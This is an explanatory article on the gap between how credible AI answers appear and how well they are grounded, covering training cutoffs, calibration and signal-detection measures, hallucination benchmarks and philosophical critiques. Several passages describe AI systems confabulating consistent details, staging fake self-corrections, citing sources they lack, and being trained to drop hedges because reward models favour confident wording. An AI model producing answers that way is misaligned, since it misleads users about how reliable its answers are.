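# How trustworthy AI answers seem and how well they are grounded in facts

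## What trust is, and what a language model can draw on

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a short word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token by how likely it is to follow the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them factual questions, such as when a deadline falls, what a drug does or how much a company earned last quarter. Users see the answer, its tone and perhaps some links, but usually can't see what the answer is based on. It may repeat something that thousands of documents agree on, summarise a web page the system has just opened, or be based on very little, and the prose can look much the same in each case. So an answer's credibility cues (the features that make it believable) may not reflect its epistemic grounding (its connection to the facts it is about).

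### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. People can therefore trust a source that isn't trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something more. Someone who relies on an alarm clock may feel disappointed when it breaks, but has no reason to feel betrayed. On many accounts, trust also involves the trusted person's motive, such as goodwill towards the person who trusts them.

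Research on AI answers mostly leaves out motives and usually defines trust as a user's belief that a system's answers are right. Researchers measure this belief by ratings or stated confidence. Reliance means acting on an answer or adopting it, whether or not the user reports trusting it. Trustworthiness depends mainly on how often the system is right on a given kind of question and whether it signals when it may be wrong.

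Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust from reliance in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* A person who trusts a system may still do the job alone when a mistake would be serious, while a person under time pressure may adopt an answer without trusting it much. They also distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness a user perceives. Users cannot observe actual trustworthiness, so they infer it from cues, much as people infer from colourful clothes that someone is an extravert. Users judge a system accurately only if it provides cues relevant to its reliability and they notice and interpret those cues correctly.

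More trust is an improvement only where the system is reliable. An imaginary assistant correctly answers 95 of 100 questions about well-documented history and 40 of 100 about last month's company results. Its users accept 60 answers of each kind, roughly at random, until a friendlier design persuades them to accept all 100. The 40 additional answers they accept include 38 right and 2 wrong on history, but 16 right and 24 wrong on company results. A survey of trust would record the same rise for both.

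In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, and that the practical aim is to trust the trustworthy but not the untrustworthy. Her examples of failure are investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions and parents who refused a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease. She also warned against judging trustworthiness by popularity, rejecting the claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong.

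### What can connect an answer to the world

A language model's oldest connection to facts is its training text. Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and have it predict the next token across an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights after each prediction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes that model's training text as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The finished model has only the weights and does not look anything up in the training text. A user cannot trace an answer from the weights back to a document.

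A language model's weights store many facts, but the model can't always recall them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared and had it complete the sentence. To see whether the model could use the fact, they asked about it in different wordings and in both directions, such as where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then among the strongest models, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of them without first writing out intermediate reasoning. Models did worst on rare facts and reversed questions. When they reasoned before answering, the models recovered 40–65% of the facts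 they had stored but could not recall directly.

Those storage figures somewhat overstate how much the models store in general, since developers are especially likely to include Wikipedia in the training text. The result still matters for trust, because a wrong answer does not necessarily mean that the training text lacked the fact. The model may answer one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly, and the user sees only one of those answers.

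Training text also ends at some date, the training cutoff, and the weights hold nothing about later events. This date is less definite than it sounds. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025, but the company puts the limit of the model's reliable knowledge at February 2025. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared such dates with models' performance on 9,000 four-option questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. Haiku 4.5 scored 37.0% on facts from January 2025 and 27.2% on facts from February, where guessing would give 25%. In other models the decline took longer. Claude Haiku 5.5's scores began to fall on facts from October 2025 and reached their lower level only on facts from June 2026. A plausible reason is that people keep writing about an event for months or years,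 so the training text contains the least about events just before the cutoff.

A language model's answers keep the same form past the boundary of its knowledge. Li and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol state the quarterly earnings per share of 50 American companies from memory. Sol came close enough on 87% of the figures published before its knowledge began to fade, and on 31% of those published after its measured boundary. An older model's accuracy fell by about nine percentage points on the same questions, so most of Sol's drop reflects missing knowledge rather than harder questions. Because the test required a number every time, the form of Sol's answers did not show which period they belonged to.

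A model's own answer about its training cutoff may be unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists Claude Sonnet 4 as giving April 2024, while its developer gave January 2025. The developer's date is not a strict limit either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that this date may cover only the first stage of training, and that user ratings from a later stage can introduce traces of newer events.

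Text in the conversation can supply information the model lacks. Users paste in contracts or reports, and developers add a system prompt, a standing set of instructions and information that the model receives before the user's first message. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows that the system prompt of Claude Opus 5 includes a notice about recent events. According to the notice, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on June 12, 2026 to comply with US export controls, the government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1. The notice adds that these events happened after the training data ends, so the notice is Claude's only source for them.

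A document can supply facts that are too recent, too private or too obscure to be in the model's weights. But a false document would lead to false answers, written just as smoothly. Input length is also limited, although the limit can be large (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 922,000 tokens for that model). The model can also misread or override the document. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that supplying relevant documents has begun to raise accuracy, but not to 100%.

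Web search supplies documents automatically. The system sends a query, receives pages and writes its answer with their text in view. This gives it access to information from after its training cutoff and can give the user something to inspect. But the pages may be wrong, the query may be poor, and a linked page may not support the sentence beside it. A model can also write "according to the agency's official notice" whether or not it has the notice. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed answers from a collection of real conversations up to 2025. They found that 31.9% of the answers invoked research, experts or another outside authority, and 1.33% included a written-out web address. Saved conversations can lose links that the user saw on screen, so the true gap is probably smaller.

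Calculators and code supply results that follow from their inputs. A model working from its weights may get the number of days between March 14 and November 2 wrong, while a short program will return 233 every time. But the program can't check whether November 2 is the right deadline, so if the model recalled that date incorrectly, the answer will be wrong even though the calculation is exact.

### How ratings shape the manner of an answer

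After its first training, a language model can continue text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then train it further, often using human ratings. People compare or score answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developers then adjust the language model's weights so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. This can reinforce anything raters like, including features unrelated to accuracy. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) attributes the headings, lists and tidy structure of assistant prose partly to raters who prefer well-organised text.

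Confidence is one such feature. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five publicly available reward models on pairs of answers that differed only in an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged, although the hedged version is better because it at least warns the reader. When the hedge came before the correct answer instead, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Training a language model to maximize such scores rewards it for dropping its hedges on right and wrong answers alike.

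Whether ratings make a model sound more or less sure depends on who does the rating. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked at a dataset in which an AI model, GPT-4V, had scored answers about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. So ratings don't always make models sound surer. They move the tone towards whatever the rater rewards, whether that is confidence or caution.

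This later training can leave a model's stored facts where they were. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared open models before and after it. They ran a model on a false statement, replaced one piece of its internal activity with the matching piece from a true statement, and recorded whether its answer moved from false to true. Repeating this across the network maps where the model draws on the fact. For the Llama models, the maps from before and after later training correlated at about 0.98 or higher. The internal direction that governs refusals did change. The test covered only simple statements, such as which country a city is in, and models far smaller than today's leading ones.

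Later training sometimes changes the content of answers. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded models only for correct answers to factual questions and then tested them on facts that had not appeared in that training. Accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms; on one set of questions, a Llama model went from 30% to 46%. Most of the gain came from better access to facts already in the weights. Given 256 attempts, the model before this training could usually produce the answer that the trained one gave first. The reward was also for correctness itself, which a rater's approval only approximates.

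### One wrong date in four manners

Suppose a user mentions that Anthropic suspended access to two models on June 12, 2026, and asks when access returned. The assistant's training text ends in January 2026. It has no system-prompt notice, no search and no other document. The right answer is July 1, and the assistant lands on June 24. It could put this in several ways:

- "Access returned on June 24, 2026."
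- "The government lifted the controls on June 23, and access returned the next day, June 24, twelve days after the suspension."
- "Access returned on June 19. Let me correct that: it was June 24."
- "I understand why you would think it was July 1, but I can't agree. Access returned on June 24." (Here the user has just suggested July 1.)

The second answer is consistent, since June 23 is the day before June 24, and June 24 is twelve days after June 12. But the model wrote these details to fit one another and took none of them from a record of the event. In the third answer, the assistant replaced one guess with another. It seems to have checked its work, but it consulted nothing between giving the first date and the second. The fourth answer shows that the assistant is not simply deferring to the user, a habit researchers call sycophancy, but in this case the user was right.

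The grounding is the same throughout. The assistant has the date of the suspension, which the user supplied, and no information about the return. Changing the grounding requires changing the information available to the assistant. If someone adds the notice from Claude's system prompt to the conversation, the assistant can reply, "Access returned on July 1, 2026." That answer is as unhedged as the first one but far better grounded.

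Readers do not reliably distinguish correctness, groundedness and consistency. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds, and the evaluators often confused the three. As the tasks grew denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. Surface cues can still be informative. For example, an assistant might correct itself because a search result contradicted its first draft, in which case the correction reflects a real check. How often an answer's manner matches its grounding is an empirical question.

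There are three main views of the relationship between how trustworthy AI answers seem and how well they are grounded in facts: that plausible text is replacing knowledge, that models contain more information about their own accuracy than their answers convey, and that trust must rest on checks outside the answer. Five questions test these views: whether a consistent answer is more likely to be true, whether self-critique shows that an answer has been checked, whether a model that does not flatter is more reliable, whether citations and web search tie an answer to the facts, and whether people learn from experience which answers to trust.

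## How trust and reliability are measured separately

To answer each of these questions, researchers measure what people believed or did about a set of AI answers, separately measure whether those answers were right, and then compare the two. To judge whether the answers were right, they need the ground truth, meaning the correct answers, established independently of the system and the user.

### Ratings, stated confidence and behaviour

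The quickest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they agree with a statement such as "I trust this assistant", perhaps on a scale from 1 to 7. Average ratings can show that people like one design better than another. But a 5 has no fixed meaning, and no fact about the assistant would make 5 the correct rating, so a rating can't by itself be too high or too low.

People's stated confidence in answers can be checked against how often those answers are correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a model's answer and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. If someone's confidence is well calibrated and they give 80% to a large number of answers, about 80% of those answers should be correct.

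Behaviour is a third kind of evidence, but agreeing with an assistant isn't necessarily relying on it. Someone who already believed that Canberra is the capital of Australia doesn't change their answer when an assistant says the same. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts acceptance only where a person's first decision differed from the AI's recommendation. For studies that didn't record first decisions, the paper estimates acceptance by comparing people who saw the advice with people who didn't. Suppose 40% of people answer a question correctly without advice and 70% of those given correct advice do. The advice raised the figure by 30 percentage points out of a possible 60, so the estimated acceptance rate is 50%. This method estimates the rate for a group but can't show which individuals changed their minds.

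For numerical estimates, a common measure is weight on advice, the fraction of the distance towards the advice that a person moves. Someone who first guesses 100, sees an AI estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites the objection that this measure doesn't capture whether people can tell good advice from bad. A person who always moves halfway gets 0.5 regardless of how good the advice is.

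People's ratings and behaviour can differ for rational reasons, because what people do depends on the stakes and their alternatives as well as on their beliefs. Suppose a user has no idea how to answer a four-option question and thinks the assistant is 40% likely to be right. She doesn't trust it much, but she should still adopt its answer, because a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right. A lack of alternatives may also explain why more accurate confidence didn't lead to more accurate choices in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. A person who rightly doubts an answer may have nothing better to replace it with.

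Trust ratings and behaviour can also differ because a questionnaire at the end of a session usually asks about the system as a whole, while behaviour concerns one answer at a time. In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants judged each answer right or wrong, rated their confidence and trust, and rated the system overall at the end. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgment, which gave them a reason to look for mistakes. Ratings may also not reflect differences in quality. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Manasi Sharma and colleagues in which people saw model responses one at a time and gave equal trust ratings whether or not the explanation matched how the model had reached its answer.

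### Testing what a model knows

The simplest test of a model's knowledge is closed-book, meaning the model has to answer from its weights, without documents or search. One of the most widely reported is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. An automated question writer produced its 6,000 short-answer questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The model is instructed to answer only if it is confident, and another model grades each reply. On the heating value of coal coke, for example, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty and gives no figure counts as not attempted.

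With *c* correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, the test reports three figures:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{Net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Accuracy gives zero points for both wrong answers and abstentions, so a model can maximize its accuracy by always guessing. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer. A guess with probability *q* of being right then adds 2*q* − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when *q* is above 50%. The one-point penalty is a choice, and with a three-point penalty *q* would have to be above 75%.

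The hallucination rate is the share of questions on which the model stated something false, out of those it failed to get right. When the test appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 had one of the highest accuracies, 39%, and a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Those figures imply net scores of about −10 for GPT-5 and −6 for Haiku, although GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly. The best net score was 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36, so the net score isn't a complete measure of usefulness either.

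Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first in December 2026, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures mean it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or partly answered. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half the questions it didn't answer correctly. Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so they were wrong on at most about 4% of all questions. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates about 1.7 billion weights, had the third-lowest rate, 8%. A model that small almost certainly gets a low rate by declining most of the questions, so the rate should be read alongside accuracy.

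Easier questions don't explain the rise from 4.8 to 67. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions it had published and those most models could already answer, and added new ones, which lowered most models' scores. It also revised ambiguous and erroneous questions. Memorised questions don't seem to be a large problem in the new version, since net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models.

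Two models can have the same net score and still differ in ways that matter to a user. In September 2026, on the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, against 65.4% and 63.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5. The newer model therefore answered 23.8% of the questions wrongly and the older one 22.0%, which gives both a net score of 43.4. The newer model tried more questions, and its extra answers were right as often as they were wrong. Someone brainstorming pub-quiz questions could reasonably accept the extra wrong answers to get the extra right ones, but a pharmacist could not.

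"Hallucination rate" also refers to several calculations. One version, in *KGHaluBench* (2026), divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model attempted. With the same answers, Fable 5.1's rate would be about 25% by this calculation instead of 72.6%. Developers can also revise their own figures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. The same edit lowered the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance.

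Most closed-book tests assume one right answer per question. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) instead uses obscure facts on which reliable accounts differ. A model gets full credit only if it gives every verified account and nothing false, and the scoring distinguishes incomplete answers from wrong ones. A user who sees only one of two accounts, stated without qualification, may be too confident in it even though nothing in the answer is false.

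Closed-book scores provide little information about how a model handles events after its training cutoff. Fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions concerned information that first became public in 2025. A model without search should usually decline to answer questions about events after its cutoff, so a good test would measure how often it does. The earnings questions that Li and colleagues put to GPT-5.6 Sol could not measure this because they required a number every time. A test that allowed the model to decline, and used matched questions from before and after the cutoff, would show whether it declines more often when asked about later events.

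These tests also don't cover an assistant that works from documents. To test one, graders compare the claims in its output with the sources. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test that Artificial Analysis built with the legal AI company Harvey, has 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice and checks every piece of work against the task's documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets all the other criteria. These checks don't establish whether the documents themselves are correct.

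### One hundred answers and two groups of users

The measures that join the two sides are easiest to follow on an invented example. An assistant gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong. Two groups of users rate every answer, and for simplicity each group gives one joint rating per answer, either 90% or 40%. They accept the answers they rate at 90% and reject the others. Both groups put 90% on 60 answers and 40% on 40 answers, so their average confidence is the same, 70%. They differ in which answers they choose:

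- Group A accepts 42 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and rejects 18 right and 22 wrong.
- Group B accepts 54 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and rejects 6 right and 34 wrong.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, giving larger bins more weight:

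$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a bin, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Of the 60 answers Group A rated at 90%, 42 were right, or 70%, which is 20 points below the rating. Of the 40 answers it rated at 40%, 18 were right, or 45%, which is 5 points above the rating. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

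ECE ignores the direction of each difference, so overconfidence and underconfidence look alike. It also needs a lot of data. Steyvers and colleagues had only 40 ratings from each participant, too few to fill the bins, so they calculated ECE for whole groups. Most importantly, ECE doesn't reward telling right answers from wrong ones. If 60 of 100 answers were right, someone who put 60% on every answer would have a perfect ECE of 0 even with no idea which ones were right.

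The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (C_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer rated at 90% adds 0.01 to group A's total and a wrong answer rated at 90% adds 0.81, so confident mistakes raise the total most. Group A's total is 25, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The person who put 60% on everything, knowing the assistant's success rate but reading none of the answers, would score 0.24, slightly better than group A, which read them all.

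The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a bad score doesn't show which one is poor. Researchers therefore often report it alongside ECE. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports both for a confidence score based on a model's agreement with itself. The Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. If 90 of the 100 answers were right, giving every answer 90% confidence would lower the score to 0.09 without any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

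Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, has a measure of its own. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $N_r$ right and $N_w$ wrong answers, and ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_r N_w}\sum_{i \in \text{right}}\ \sum_{j \in \text{wrong}} \left[ I(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2} I(C_i = C_j) \right]$$

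The indicator *I* is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The example has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In group A, the right answer has the higher rating in 924 pairs and the two tie in 1,152. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (924 + 576) / 2,400 = 0.625, while chance would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it would be the same if the group had said 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 40%, even though the group would then be almost certain of every answer.

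These measures apply to a model's confidence as well as to people's. Researchers can often read off the probability that a model assigns to its own answer, which users don't normally see. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between people's confidence and the model's the calibration gap, and the difference in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones the discrimination gap. They compare the two sides by ECE and AUROC:

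$$\text{Calibration gap} = \text{ECE}_{\text{people}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{model}} \qquad \text{Discrimination gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{model}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{people}}$$

Suppose the assistant in the example has an internal confidence of 90% in the 60 answers that group B accepted and 15% in the other 40. It is then perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.875. The calibration gap is 0.14 for group A and 0.10 for group B, and the discrimination gap is 0.25 for group A and 0 for group B. This calibration gap can be 0 even when users' confidence differs greatly from the model's. If the model's confidence were 10 points too low on every answer and its users' confidence 10 points too high, their ECEs would be equal. Comparing average confidence, which is 70% for both groups and 60% for the model, is therefore also useful.

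Neither gap shows whether the model deserves trust. A model that is usually wrong and poor at judging its own answers could have gaps of 0 if its users judged those answers equally poorly.

### Accepting right answers and accepting wrong ones

When people only accept or reject answers, the basic measures are the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. The second is the rate of overreliance. Group A accepts 42 of the 60 right answers (70%) and 18 of the 40 wrong ones (45%). Reporting only one rate can mislead, because a person who accepts every answer scores 100% on the right ones.

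Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of answers judged correct that are in fact wrong:

$$\text{False trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers judged correct}}{\text{all answers judged correct}}$$

Group A's false trust is 18 out of 60, or 30%. Dividing the same 18 mistakes by 40 instead would give 45%, and this difference in denominators is easy to miss when comparing studies. False trust also leaves out the right answers that people reject, so someone who accepts only one answer, which happens to be right, has a false trust of 0 despite learning almost nothing from the assistant.

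A change in these rates can come from better judgment or just from a greater willingness to say "correct". Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for people trying to pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets it out, an observer weighs some amount of evidence and reports a signal whenever it exceeds a threshold. Here the signal is a right answer, and the evidence is how convincing the answer seems. With *H* as the share of right answers accepted and *F* as the share of wrong answers accepted, sensitivity (*d′*) and bias, or criterion (*c*), are:

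$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. A *d′* of 0 means the person can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A negative *c* means the person tends to accept answers, and a positive *c* means they tend to reject them. For group A, *z*(0.70) is 0.52 and *z*(0.45) is −0.13, which gives a *d′* of 0.65 and a *c* of −0.20.

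| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| AUROC | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45% | 15% |
| False trust | 30% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.65 | 2.32 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.20 | −0.12 |

A survey of average trust would show no difference between the groups, and their ECE differs only slightly. Yet group A accepted three times as many wrong answers. Group B's remaining calibration error comes from the answers it doubted. It gave them a 40% chance of being right, but only 15% were. This error did no harm because the group rejected those answers anyway.

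Now suppose the developer gives the assistant a warmer tone, and group A accepts 51 right answers and 26 wrong ones. It accepts more right answers than before, and its number of correct judgments rises from 64 to 65. But *d′* stays at 0.65, while *c* moves from −0.20 to −0.71. The group is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones and is only saying "correct" more often. AUROC falls from 0.625 to 0.60 because, with only two levels of confidence, it partly depends on how readily people say "correct". A finer confidence scale reduces this problem.

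This separation assumes that sensitivity stays the same when willingness to accept changes. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this assumption on language models by telling them that 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written, then asking them to judge each text. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where the model did not give nearly the same answer to every text, and sensitivity shifted reliably in 3 of them. The assumption therefore held approximately for those models, but this is not direct evidence about people.

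If a participant in a small study sees four right answers and accepts all four, *H* is 1 and *z*(*H*) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to add half a success to the count and one to the total, giving 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. With so few answers, the correction strongly affects the result, so it is better to estimate sensitivity from many more answers.

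### How the share of wrong answers changes the result

Researchers often choose how many of the answers in a study are wrong. If *w* is that share, false trust is

$$\text{False trust} = \frac{F\,w}{F\,w + H\,(1-w)}$$

so it can change a great deal while people's judgment stays the same. With the acceptance rates from the example held fixed, the two groups would have the following levels of false trust:

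| Share of answers that are wrong | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 40% | 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 39% | 14% |
| 80% | 72% | 40% |

Group B, which has a poor assistant, shows higher false trust than group A, which has a good one. For a related reason, Palod and colleagues made half the answers in their study wrong. With a nearly perfect assistant, even people who accept everything rarely go wrong, so every kind of explanation appears to work well. When half the answers are wrong, differences between explanations are easier to see, and comparisons within the study are fair because every participant faces the same mix. But the resulting percentages don't estimate how often people are misled in daily use, where the share of wrong answers may be much lower or, on obscure or recent topics, higher.

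The acceptance rates may not stay fixed either. People who have seen an assistant make several mistakes may become stricter, and they would often be right to. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for how strict a checker should be. In simplified form, rejecting an answer pays when the evidence is at least *β* times as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one:

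$$\beta = \frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\text{cost of rejecting a right answer}}{\text{cost of accepting a wrong one}}$$

If 60 out of 100 answers are right and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, *β* is 1.5. If 95 are right, *β* is 19, and only strong signs of error justify rejecting an answer. If accepting a wrong answer is then 20 times as serious as rejecting a right one, *β* drops to 0.95, and slight doubts are enough. The same work defines over-reliance as using a criterion too lenient for the stakes, so a user can accept an occasional wrong answer without over-relying on the assistant. Values of *c* from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the error rates and the seriousness of mistakes were similar.

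## The view that plausible text is taking the place of knowledge

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi and his co-authors use the word *epistemia* for a condition in which plausible wording takes the place of evaluation. People accept an answer because it sounds right, although neither they nor the system that wrote it has considered whether it is right. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) makes the fullest case that language models cause this condition and that better models will not end it.

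In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), Quattrociocchi illustrates the view with an imagined doctor who has never encountered a body but has read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis usually sounds. The doctor's explanations might be fluent and comforting, but a patient who found this out would lose confidence even without catching a wrong diagnosis.

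### How human and machine judgement differ

Quattrociocchi and colleagues start from a change in how people get information. A search engine returns a list of documents, and users have to compare them and decide which to believe. A language model returns one finished answer that hides any disagreement among the sources. Users can accept it without comparing sources or deciding which to believe, and on this view the model doesn't do either for them.

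Some proponents of this view describe text generation as a random walk on a graph. Each token is a point on the graph, and each step is a sample from the distribution $P(\cdot \mid c_t)$, where $c_t$ is the text so far. They argue that true and false continuations come from the same distribution and that the procedure does not distinguish between them. A larger model estimates the probabilities better but follows the same procedure.

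They then divide human judgement into seven stages and set a machine counterpart beside each. They call the differences fault lines:

| Fault line | What people bring to a judgement | What a language model has instead |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Perception and social experience | Text |
| Parsing | A grasp of the situation and of people's intentions | Text cut into tokens |
| Experience | Memories, intuitive physics and psychology, learned concepts | Statistical associations |
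| Motivation | Emotions, goals and values | No aims of its own |
| Causality | Causal models, and thoughts about what would have happened otherwise | Correlations |
| Metacognition | A sense of their own uncertainty, and the ability to withhold judgement | No such sense, and a need to always produce some output |
| Value | Commitments with real stakes | Predictions of the next token |

These differences don't all matter equally for factual answers. Emotions, goals and stakes matter less, since a railway timetable has none of them and travellers are right to rely on it. Grounding matters more, because it concerns what an answer could be based on. Metacognition may matter most, because if a model has no sense of its own uncertainty, "I'm not sure" is only another likely phrase, and users can't treat it as a warning.

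Quattrociocchi also offers evidence from an experiment, described in Scientific American, in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources and justified their ratings. The models often reached similar conclusions to the people, but the people referred to outside facts, earlier events and experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language. This is fairly weak evidence about how the models judged, since a written justification may not describe how its writer reached the rating. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about the consequences, writing only that delegating judgement to models may shift evaluation towards pattern-based approximation.

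### Why high accuracy would not remove the problem

The most distinctive claim of Quattrociocchi and colleagues is that epistemia persists even when a system's answers are accurate and its confidence is calibrated, because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation.

Suppose a payroll clerk asks an assistant for the same tax threshold every month and gets the right figure every time. The assistant would get a perfect score on an accuracy test. But the clerk can't explain the figure to an employee who disputes it. If the threshold changes and the assistant repeats the old figure, the clerk has no habit of checking that would catch the mistake.

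Accuracy still matters in this example, because the outdated figure is an error. But the example shows that today's error rate can leave out harm that appears later, when conditions change. This version of the claim is plausible. The stronger claim, that people lose something even if the answers stay right forever, needs a further argument about why their own understanding matters.

Definitions of epistemia also vary. The 2025 paper calls it an architectural phenomenon rather than a psychological quirk, while the article in Scientific American calls it a flaw in how people interpret the models. Careful readers may avoid a flaw in interpretation, but better habits among users can't remove a problem in the architecture. Experiments on users can detect a flaw in interpretation but can't show much about architecture.

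### The older argument from indifference to truth

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made a related argument in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024). They take the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced with indifference to truth, such as that of a student pretending to have done the reading. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

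Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of its output, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from its purpose, which is to produce text that resembles human writing, and that is an aim to be convincing rather than accurate. They call such output soft bullshit, which requires no intention to mislead. Hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do, and they say only that ChatGPT may produce it, since that depends on contested views about minds. They also object to the word "hallucination", because a model produces false sentences in the same way as true ones, and on their account its output is bullshit even when it is true.

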